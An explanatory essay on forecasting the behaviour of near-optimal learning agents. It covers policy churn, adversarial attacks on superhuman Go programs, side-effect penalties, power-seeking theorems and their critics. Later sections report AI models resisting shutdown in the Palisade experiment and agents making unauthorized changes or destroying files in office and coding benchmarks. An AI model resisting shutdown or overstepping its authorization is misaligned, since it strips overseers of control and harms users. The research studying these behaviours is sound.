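In reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error to earn a reward. Researchers have measured how much a program's actions can change without affecting its results. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two programs learning to play Atari video games. Each program estimates the value of every action and prefers the one with the highest estimate. A single update to the program's neural network changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of game states. One program makes about ten million updates during training, so its preferred action in each state changes about a million times on average. The researchers asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a 10% change would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

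Late in training on Pong, the program's preferred action still changed in about 5% of states with each update, even though its performance had levelled off and was arguably optimal. A list of its preferred actions would therefore have been partly wrong after the next update, but a forecast that it would keep scoring well would have been correct.

Schaul and colleagues found that most of the program's changes were between actions that were not equivalent, even though these games have many ties. For example, a falling character may not respond to the controls, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. Adding redundant actions also had little effect on the rate of change. They think the main cause is noisy updates to a deep network, where each update can affect every state. Near-ties seem to contribute, because a training method that widens the gap between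 the best and second-best actions made the changes less frequent. The rate of change is therefore better evidence about the training process than about how many near-optimal policies there are. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that unintended changes in value estimates and in policies reinforce each other during training.

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, deliberately searched for different near-optimal policies. Their method finds policies that differ as much as possible while each earns at least a chosen fraction of the best value, which they estimate from a policy trained only for the task. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, with the fraction set at 90%, and found ten policies. Depending on the policy, the walker stood on both legs, stood on one leg with the other lifted forwards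 or backwards, spread its legs, or stamped. All ten policies stood up, but their stances varied. Lowering the required fraction allowed more variety, as the definition of slack implies.

They also tested the policies on walkers with altered bodies or failing motors, trying each policy ten times and keeping the best. Under large changes, the chosen policy earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained without regard to variety. So policies that perform about equally well in normal conditions can perform very differently when conditions change. An experiment like this can show that near-optimal policies don't all share a feature, but it can't show that they do, because there may be an undiscovered near-optimal policy that lacks it.

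In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) did something similar with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They trained one network to act as a team of ten players, and rewarded nine of them both for winning and for putting their pieces on different squares from the others. The team chose an average of 2.45 different moves in each of more than 3,000 opening positions when each player searched 400 lines of play before moving. The player trained only to win was still about 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, and choosing the most suitable player for each opening raised the advantage to 50.

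When the players searched 100,000 lines instead, the average fell to 1.65 moves. We would expect this if stronger play leaves fewer good options. But the players had trained with 400 searches, and the researchers suggest that their variety may have been fitted to that number.

More recent work shows that designers can remove much of this variation. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small test problem full of near-ties, in which 500 training runs produced 168 different policies. A planner that tolerated small differences in value reduced the number to 12. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes separately trained policies more alike by keeping their choices more random where their value estimates are still unreliable. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the differences between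 runs by up to a factor of 100 without lowering performance, though training took somewhat longer. A predictor who knows that designers used such a method can forecast more of an agent's actions than they could from its goal alone.

### Superhuman programs that lose

A player's strong record can mislead a predictor if the next opponent is unusual. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Yet these programs lose to human amateurs. In their main attack, they surround a group of KataGo's stones that forms a ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the group. The same attack sometimes beat other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

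In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training. The researchers also trained a version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and built a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The first two defences worked well against the original attack, but new attackers beat all three programs. Even when the defenders searched 65,536 positions per move, the attackers won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, 42% against the version trained in rounds, and 78% against the vision transformer.

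Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A new one tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against a late 2023 version that searched 512 positions per move, though it worked less well against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less compute than finding it, so they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But none of the defences they tried was as robust as a human player.

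The lower bound still holds here. An amateur can beat the original attacker, so some plan has a value of nearly 1 against it, and a near-optimal player would almost always win. KataGo is not near-optimal against this opponent. Dangerous rings are like the delivery robot's fallen tree. They are too rare in ordinary games for mistakes to lower the average result much, but the attacker creates one in nearly every game. A record against ordinary opponents therefore can't justify assuming a small slack against an opponent that searches for weaknesses.

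A different kind of mistake occurs in fortresses, chess positions where one side has much less material but the other side can't break through. Stockfish can evaluate such a position as winning even when a human sees at once that it is a draw. It may correct this evaluation only when its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game, after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The program may not be playing badly, because no move wins, but a predictor who trusted its evaluation would wrongly forecast a win.

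Zahavy and colleagues tested a quickly trained AlphaZero on 53 positions, including fortresses, and it solved fewer than 4%. After the program played against itself from those positions, it solved 96%. The researchers concluded that the program had failed at first because the positions were unlike anything in its training, not because they were beyond its abilities. Such positions are rare in real games, so Stockfish can misjudge them and still beat every human.

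### What counts as winning outside a game

People often compare advanced AI to the chess engine Stockfish to argue that humans would lose a conflict with it, even if humans couldn't predict its moves. Critics object that chess has two players, a clear winner and no way for both sides to win, and that it isn't obvious what these features correspond to in the real world. There might be many AI systems and many groups of people, with partly shared interests. An AI might not want to win anything. And "winning" could mean killing everyone or just ending up with more resources than humans, which are very different outcomes for the losers.

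On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares address the broader question of whether anyone can predict a superintelligence's behaviour. They predict only that smarter AIs will more reliably "reach whatever destination they were steering toward", so they don't need to define "winning". That answers the complaint about the word, but a predictor who doesn't know the AI's goal can forecast only that the AI will probably achieve it.

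It also doesn't show that anyone has to lose. Two friends driving to different airports can both arrive on time, so predicting that each will arrive doesn't imply a conflict unless they need the same car. To predict that humans would lose, one has to argue separately that the AI's goal conflicts with theirs and that it could achieve its goal despite their resistance. We can predict that Stockfish will win at chess without making either argument, because the rules guarantee the conflict and past games show who is stronger.

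## Predicting which failures will be avoided

A passenger who trusts the driver can predict that the car won't go off a bridge, even without knowing which bridge it will cross. Similarly, the predictor only needs to know that a certain action would be a serious mistake, not how well the agent could do at best. The forecast relies on the performance difference lemma, a result from reinforcement learning that splits a policy's total shortfall into the amounts it loses at each step.

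### Adding up the mistakes

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma for any two policies. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's work from 1960. For forecasting, we need the case where one of the two policies is optimal.

Let V*(s) be the best value the agent can still obtain from situation s, and let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a there and acting perfectly afterwards. The action gives up

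g(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

This is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. It is never negative, because no action can beat the best. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, with γ below 1. If B is the best possible value and V is the value of the agent's policy, the lemma states that

B − V = the average of g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …,

where g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on are the amounts the agent gives up along its own path.

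The proof uses the fact that Q*(s, a) is the average of the immediate reward plus γ times the best value of the next situation. The amount given up at a step is therefore, on average, the best value before the step, minus the reward, minus γ times the best value after it. When we discount these amounts and add them up, the best value after each step cancels the best value before the next one. This leaves the best value at the start minus the sum of the discounted rewards, which is B − V on average.

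In the delivery robot example, without discounting, a robot that leaves without charging gives up 30 points, because the most it can still earn is 66 instead of 96. If it then crosses the ice, it gives up another 6, because that trip is worth 60. The two losses add up to 36, which is the policy's total shortfall from 96.

Now suppose that the agent's policy is within the slack ε of the best, and call any action that gives up at least Δ a mistake of size Δ. Each such mistake adds at least Δ to the sum, nothing in the sum is negative, and the whole sum is at most ε on average. Therefore

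expected discounted number of mistakes of size Δ ≤ ε / Δ.

With a slack of 2, the agent makes at most 0.2 mistakes of 10 points or more on average. In a short task without discounting, at most one run in five contains such a mistake. For mistakes of 0.1 points or more, the limit is 20, which rules out almost nothing. If γ is 0.95, the discounted weights of all the steps in an endless run add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the agent could make a 0.1-point mistake at every step and still be near-optimal.

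Because discounting hides late losses, from step 32 on the limit of 0.2 no longer rules out a 10-point mistake at any particular step.

### Failures that are not mistakes

The size of a mistake depends on what the agent can still do afterwards. Dropping the parcel is a small mistake if the robot can pick it up again, and a large one if the parcel falls through the ice. A failure can also result from many small mistakes. If luck plays no part and the robot ends a trip with 0 points, its mistakes on that trip must add up to 96 points, however small each one was. With a slack of 2, this can happen on at most about 2% of trips.

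When luck plays a part, a perfect agent can fail without making a mistake, and may even choose to risk failure. Suppose a shortcut raises the robot's score by 1 point but has a one in a thousand chance of wrecking the robot and leaving it with a score of zero. The risk lowers the average score by only about 0.1 points, so the best policy takes the shortcut on every trip. This is still the best policy if the accident would also injure a pedestrian, as long as the robot's score doesn't count harm to pedestrians.

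A near-optimal policy can still make rare, disastrous mistakes, just as the delivery robot could wait at the fallen tree and stay near-optimal. With a slack of 2 points, an agent that a company runs a million times could make 2,000 mistakes that lose 1,000 points each. If scores only range from 0 to 100, no run can lose more than 100 points, so the bound cannot guarantee that a disaster happens in less than 2% of runs, however much it harms other people.

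Kakade and Langford identified a related problem in training. Improving an agent's behavior in unlikely situations barely changes its average performance, even when the agent needs those improvements to become near-optimal. They proposed starting training runs from a more even spread of situations. Testers can do something similar by deliberately putting the agent into rare situations, provided they can think of them.

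### Whose failures?

The lemma defines mistakes relative to the agent's own goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They warn that an objective that covers only one aspect of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage".

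Suppose the robot earns 50 points for moving the box and loses 1 point for each second it takes. The direct route breaks the vase and takes 10 seconds, so it earns 40 points. The route around the vase takes 11 seconds, so it earns 39.

- At slack 2, both routes are near-optimal, and a predictor can't say whether the vase will survive.
- At slack 0.5, only the direct route is near-optimal, so breaking the vase is a shared feature.
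- If the broken glass would also jam the robot's wheels and cost it 20 points, going round is a shared feature at either slack.

The owner's loss is the same whenever the vase breaks, but the forecast depends on how much reward the robot would lose or gain by breaking it. A more capable robot has less slack, so it may be more certain to break the vase.

Recent tests of AI agents show that success at a task reveals little about side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models achieved the goal in 89% of runs. In 12.8% of the successful runs, they also made a change that the user hadn't authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first. Without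 the ambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both had success rates of about 88%, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The test didn't measure how much damage the changes would do.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the actual damage agents caused in 150 coding tasks. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and doesn't append the same text again when it is rerun. One agent did this by emptying the source file. Frontier agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm the researchers were checking for. The researchers reworded tasks until weaker agents caused harm and kept the ones where this worked, so the results don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. They do show that stronger agents often cause the same harm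 as weaker ones when the task's test doesn't check for it.

Some theoretical results also concern harm that helps the agent. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources and an objective that leaves out some of what people value. They give conditions under which optimizing any such objective indefinitely makes people's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds that an agent's objective can be catastrophic even if it includes every attribute people care about.

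Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*) reach a similar conclusion for agents that maximize a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. For example, a coding agent that acted at random on an energy grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. The catastrophe result assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximizes its objective exactly, so it doesn't show how much slack would avoid the danger.

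### Making harm costly to the agent

If an agent avoids only what scores badly under its own goal, designers can try to build a penalty for harm into that goal. In the example above, a 2-point penalty for breaking the vase makes going round the best route, but at slack 2 the robot may still break it. Every near-optimal policy spares the vase only if the penalty is more than 3 points, because it must cancel the 1-point gain and still exceed the slack. With a penalty of 21, breaking the vase loses 20 points overall, so even a robot that randomizes breaks it in at most 10% of runs.

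But designers can't list everything a robot might break. Researchers have therefore looked for a general measure of disruption that discourages needless damage without stopping the agent from doing its job. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must be allowed to break eggs to make an omelette.

Their measure, *relative reachability*, penalizes the agent for making situations harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from situation x to situation y, from 0 for impossible to 1. If s is the current situation and s′ is a baseline for comparison, the penalty is

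d(s; s′) = the average over all situations y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

If breaking the vase makes half of all situations unreachable and leaves the others as easy to reach as before, the penalty is 0.5. The designer multiplies it by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the reward.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the situations with a set of auxiliary goals. For each one, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), how well it could pursue goal i after taking action a, and compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

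penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

R is the reward for the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose two auxiliary goals have values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and breaking the vase lowers the second to 2. The penalty is 4 and the scale is 16, so with λ at 0.67, breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17.

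The auxiliary goals can be random. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals also stays able to pursue the right one, which the designers may have failed to write down. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour.

The method's five test environments were gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In each one, the agent had to avoid a different failure: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

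| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP without planning | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP with planning | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalizes only losses of ability, and an agent that avoids shutdown keeps its abilities. It failed the vase test because its baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent can rescue the vase, collect the reward, and then let it break to reduce the penalty. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains.

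Comparing the world with its starting state causes a different problem. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and an agent that makes this comparison takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. In their experiments, this comparison avoided both problems for relative reachability as well as AUP.

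### Weaknesses of the penalties

Doing nothing can be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Delayed effects are also hard to penalize correctly. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt hasn't broken it yet, so it has to simulate what happens next to receive the right penalty. AUP without planning failed the off-switch test for this reason.

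The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run and reduced all the auxiliary values to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With the weight λ above 1, the agent never finished. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each gridworld that did best on a hidden score of what the designers wanted. Designers outside a gridworld can't choose it this way, because they need a penalty precisely when they don't have such a score.

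Exact relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of situations, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. AUP scales better, and Turner later applied it to more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life without sacrificing task performance, though he doesn't claim that it reliably prevents agents from seeking power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts λ after each observed harm to keep the long-run rate of harm below a chosen target.

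A deeper limitation is that these penalties protect the agent's own options, a criticism that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes of AUP and a related method. For example, a robot that locks a door and keeps the key can still go wherever it likes, but the people inside can't. The paper also describes an approach by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the agent puts its task first, then deliberately gives up performance, within an allowed slack, to reduce side effects. With just 1 point of slack, the box-moving robot could spare the vase. The paper's own proposal reverses the order, so the agent first rules out actions that unacceptably harm others, then pursues its own goal using the actions that remain.

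For today's language-model agents, developers often block dangerous actions from outside the agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that stop an agent from using a tool when the effect would be hard to reverse. It also describes a widely used standard that lets developers label tools as destructive, though the labels are only advisory. Guards work even if the agent would lose nothing by causing the harm, but someone has to recognize the dangerous actions in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of users' reports of agents damaging or leaking files, found that neither users nor agents could reliably recognize them. Of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover from the damage, 40% involved some permanent loss.

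## Staying in operation and keeping options open

The forecasts of outcomes and avoided failures relied on knowing something about the agent's goal. Without that knowledge, a predictor can still ask whether most goals would give an agent a reason to keep running. Omohundro's chess robot had such a reason, because it couldn't play if someone unplugged it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into theorems by counting the goals for which shutdown is the best choice.

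### Power as the value of having options

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step, with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines either the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A goal assigns a reward to every state, and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. The states and actions stay fixed while the goal varies. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so the agent receives that state's reward at every step from then on.

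Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over goals R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest value the agent can get starting from s if its goal is R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

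Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three exits, each leading to a different end state where the agent stays forever. Its goal gives each of the four end states, including shutdown, an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. The power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of a single draw. From the room the agent can choose the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, so the room has more power.

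These numbers depend on which goals are averaged. If every goal rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. The formula also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. By this definition, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses the policy the agent would actually find.

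### What "most goals" means

To avoid choosing a probability distribution over goals, Turner and colleagues compare each goal with its relabelled versions, which use the same rewards but assign them to different states. For example, suppose the four end states have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the 24 ways to assign these rewards, 6 give the highest reward to shutdown and 18 give it to one of the three end states beyond the room. These counts are the same for any four different rewards.

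A claim holds for "most" goals if, in every such family, at least as many versions support it as oppose it. The definition also covers a predictor's uncertain beliefs about the goal, which one can relabel in the same way. In symbols, f₁ ≥most f₂ means that for every set of beliefs D,

number of versions D′ with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′) ≥ number of versions with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′).

So "most" can mean exactly half. It also refers to a count of versions rather than a probability, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others in practice.

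They also need a definition of "more options". Each policy produces a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. Let F(s) be the set of records the agent can produce starting from s. F(s) *contains a copy* of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every record in F(s′) into a record in F(s). The two main theorems are then:

- **States with more options tend to have more power.** If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ.
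- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose actions a and a′ lead to different sets of states, which the agent can't reach in any other way. If the records available after a contain a copy of those available after a′, then P(a) ≥most P(a′) for every γ, where P is the probability that an optimal policy takes the action.

The proof uses the same swap of names. If a goal favours the action with fewer options, swapping the rewards produces a version that favours the action with more options. Different goals always produce different versions, so at least half of the goals counted favour the action with more options.

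The copy condition is hard to satisfy. It fails even in the room example if the agent discounts, because the agent reaches shutdown in one step and the other end states in two, so no swap makes the records match. Turner and colleagues therefore prove further results for agents that care only about long-run average reward. If such an agent has several states where it could stay forever, for most goals it won't end up in any particular one. A robot may still pass through the middle of a room, but it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so for most goals its best policy avoids shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour dodging the ghost, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

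But gaining power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example where an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3, and moving to the state with more power is optimal for only a third of goals.

### All good policies or most goals

The theorems concern optimal policies, so a predictor also needs to know what happens when a policy can be slightly worse than optimal. In the room example, let X be the reward for shutdown and M the highest of the other three rewards, and let a policy's value be the reward of the end state it reaches. Choosing the room is optimal whenever M is greater than X, which is true for 75% of goals because each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward.

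Now let the slack be 0.1. A policy that accepts shutdown earns X instead of M, so for a given goal every near-optimal policy avoids shutdown if M − X is more than 0.1. The chance that all three rewards are below m is m³, so M has density 3m². For each m above 0.1, the chance that X is more than 0.1 below it is m − 0.1. The share of goals for which every near-optimal policy avoids shutdown is therefore

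∫ from 0.1 to 1 of (m − 0.1) × 3m² dm ≈ 0.650.

Every near-optimal policy accepts shutdown if all three other rewards are more than 0.1 below X:

∫ from 0.1 to 1 of (x − 0.1)³ dx = 0.9⁴ / 4 ≈ 0.164.

For the remaining 18.6% of goals, some near-optimal policies avoid shutdown and others accept it.

| Slack | All near-optimal policies avoid shutdown | Both kinds exist | All near-optimal policies accept shutdown |
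|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 61% | 3% |

For 65% of the possible goals, every near-optimal policy avoids shutdown. A predictor who knows that the agent has one of these goals can be certain that it will avoid shutdown. If the predictor knows only how the rewards were drawn, the probability is between 65% and 84%, depending on what agents do when some near-optimal policies avoid shutdown and others don't.

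More options don't remove the effect of slack. If the room led to 999 end states instead of three, entering it would be optimal for 99.9% of goals. But at slack 0.1, accepting shutdown would still be near-optimal for at least 10% of goals, because shutdown's reward is above 0.9 for 10% of goals, and no other reward can exceed that by more than 0.1.

In his thesis, Turner extends the theorems to near-optimal policies. If one action gives more power than another and is also more likely to be optimal, both comparisons still hold for some slack above zero. But that slack may be extremely small, and Turner writes that these results "do not seem very practically interesting". An action's probability here is the share of goals for which at least one near-optimal policy takes it. In the room example at slack 0.1, the probability is 84% for avoiding shutdown and 35% for accepting it. The total exceeds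 100% because some goals have near-optimal policies of both kinds. Turner points out that an agent's rule for breaking ties could make it seek power less often than these probabilities suggest.

### Agents that don't optimize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers any decision procedure, optimal or not, with an adjustable setting, such as a goal or the reward function used in training. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if relabelling turns each setting that leads to A into n settings that lead to B, without ever producing the same setting twice. At least n times as many settings then lead to B as to A.

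In their example, Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximizes value survives in four of the six possible orders, and so does an agent that minimizes it. A satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, always survives in two of the orders and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. An agent that ignores value and picks an outcome at random survives two times out of three.

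The result follows from there being more outcomes in which Pac-Man lives, so the agent doesn't need to plan or care about surviving. The result does depend on whether the agent chooses among outcomes or among moves. Turner and Tadepalli also discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible opening moves. If four of them are fatal, a procedure that can be retargeted among moves will choose a fatal move under most settings, but a procedure that maximizes the value of the outcome will usually choose the safe one. They compare this with the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

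Choosing among distant outcomes takes skill. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program, can't learn to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever its reward function. Go-Explore explores much better and can probably be retargeted by changing its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, so the tendency to seek power will grow with capability. They add that their results are no cause for concern if the AI's goals match human interests.

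### Agents with learned goals

Krakovna and Kramár (2023) count only the goals that are consistent with an agent's training, because training doesn't pick goals at random (*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*). Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour was consistent with wanting either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

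Krakovna and Kramár then consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down but can't return to any state it visited in training. Training provides no information about the rewards of the new states, so swapping these rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose shutdown is optimal under one such goal. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state it can keep revisiting makes shutdown suboptimal. If there are n states it can keep revisiting, shutdown is suboptimal under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training, which is at least 99% when n is 99.

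The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training selects this goal at random from those that fit, and that no reward is negative. It also assumes that shutdown gives its reward only once, while the agent can collect other rewards repeatedly. These last two assumptions favour staying in operation from the start, because an agent that continues gives up only the single reward for shutdown. In the original model, shutdown could keep giving rewards forever.

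Turner also has doubts about treating reward functions as the goals of trained agents. His thesis claims that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". But in a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli say they use the term "reward function" somewhat loosely, and cite Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* from the same year. The essay argues that capable training methods don't necessarily produce networks that are best understood as optimizing the reward. Reward changes the network during training, but the network may not pursue reward in new situations. If so, a count of reward functions doesn't show how many trained agents would avoid shutdown.

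### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, one of which he calls *premise shifting*. The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe requires agents to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, but the theorems only show that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. An agent can seek power in their sense in order to save whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

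This objection doesn't affect the narrower forecast that agents will avoid shutdown. But Thorstad (2026) makes a related point about that forecast in a later paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, noting that a catastrophe would get in the way of many goals. Even if most goals favour staying in operation in ordinary situations, they may not when doing so would lead to one.

The *Dreamland problem* concerns how the theorems count options. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland had nine states where the agent could settle, the room with three exits would be optimal for only 3/12, or 25%, of goals. The counting argument for why agents avoid shutdown also implies that agents with most goals would enter a large enough Dreamland. Thorstad concludes that either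 designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like shutdown, in which case we can't predict what agents will do by counting states.

One reply is to count only differences that matter to the agent's goal. In his thesis, Turner considers goals that depend on certain features of an outcome, and he counts combinations of those features instead of states. An agent that cares only about paperclips gets the same number of paperclips wherever it counts sheep, so Dreamland gives it no more options than shutdown does. This reply avoids the absurd forecast, but it requires an assumption about what agents are likely to care about, so accepting it means partly conceding Thorstad's point.

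Thorstad's third objection is that relabelling goals reveals little about how an actual agent will behave, because the agent acts on the goal it has. He imagines choosing between helping an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of relabelled versions of his goal that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an agent that has learned to accept shutdown isn't necessarily lucky to have done so, even if most relabelled versions of its goal would favour avoiding shutdown.

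Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that we want to know what agents will do given the choices their designers make, and that theorems that assume almost nothing about designers show at most that designers should use some judgment. Tarsney also thinks results that need substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support for instrumental convergence.

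Krakovna and Kramár's result is a partial answer, because it considers only relabelled goals that the training can't rule out. But Thorstad disputes their assumption that training picks among these goals at random. He expects capable agents with broad training to generalize better than that. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a reply that doesn't rely on random selection. It argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well during training because it expects penalties for misbehaving, and that the high reward it earned would reinforce those goals. If this is right, more training of the same kind could make the problem worse, but the argument assumes that the system already has misaligned goals.

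Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems are most useful to a predictor who knows almost nothing about how an agent got its goal. Watching how the agent responds to shutdown requests gives better evidence than the theorems do.

### Experiments with language models

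A predictor that knows what the agent prefers doesn't need to count goals. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can make someone more or less likely to press its shutdown button. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it interfered with the button.

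Real agents might also care about requests. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to finish its task but still stop when someone tells it to.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested this with thirteen leading language models. As Thorstad describes the experiment, the models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

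The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

We would expect o3 and GPT-5 to change like this if they were trying to do what the user wanted. A model trying to solve all the problems can't solve the remaining ones if it shuts down, so all near-optimal policies avoid shutdown unless the slack is large. Once the user says compliance matters more, avoiding shutdown is a mistake. A strong desire to keep running, whatever the task, would not have disappeared after one instruction. Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because the model usually kept going even after the researchers had removed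 most of the ambiguity.

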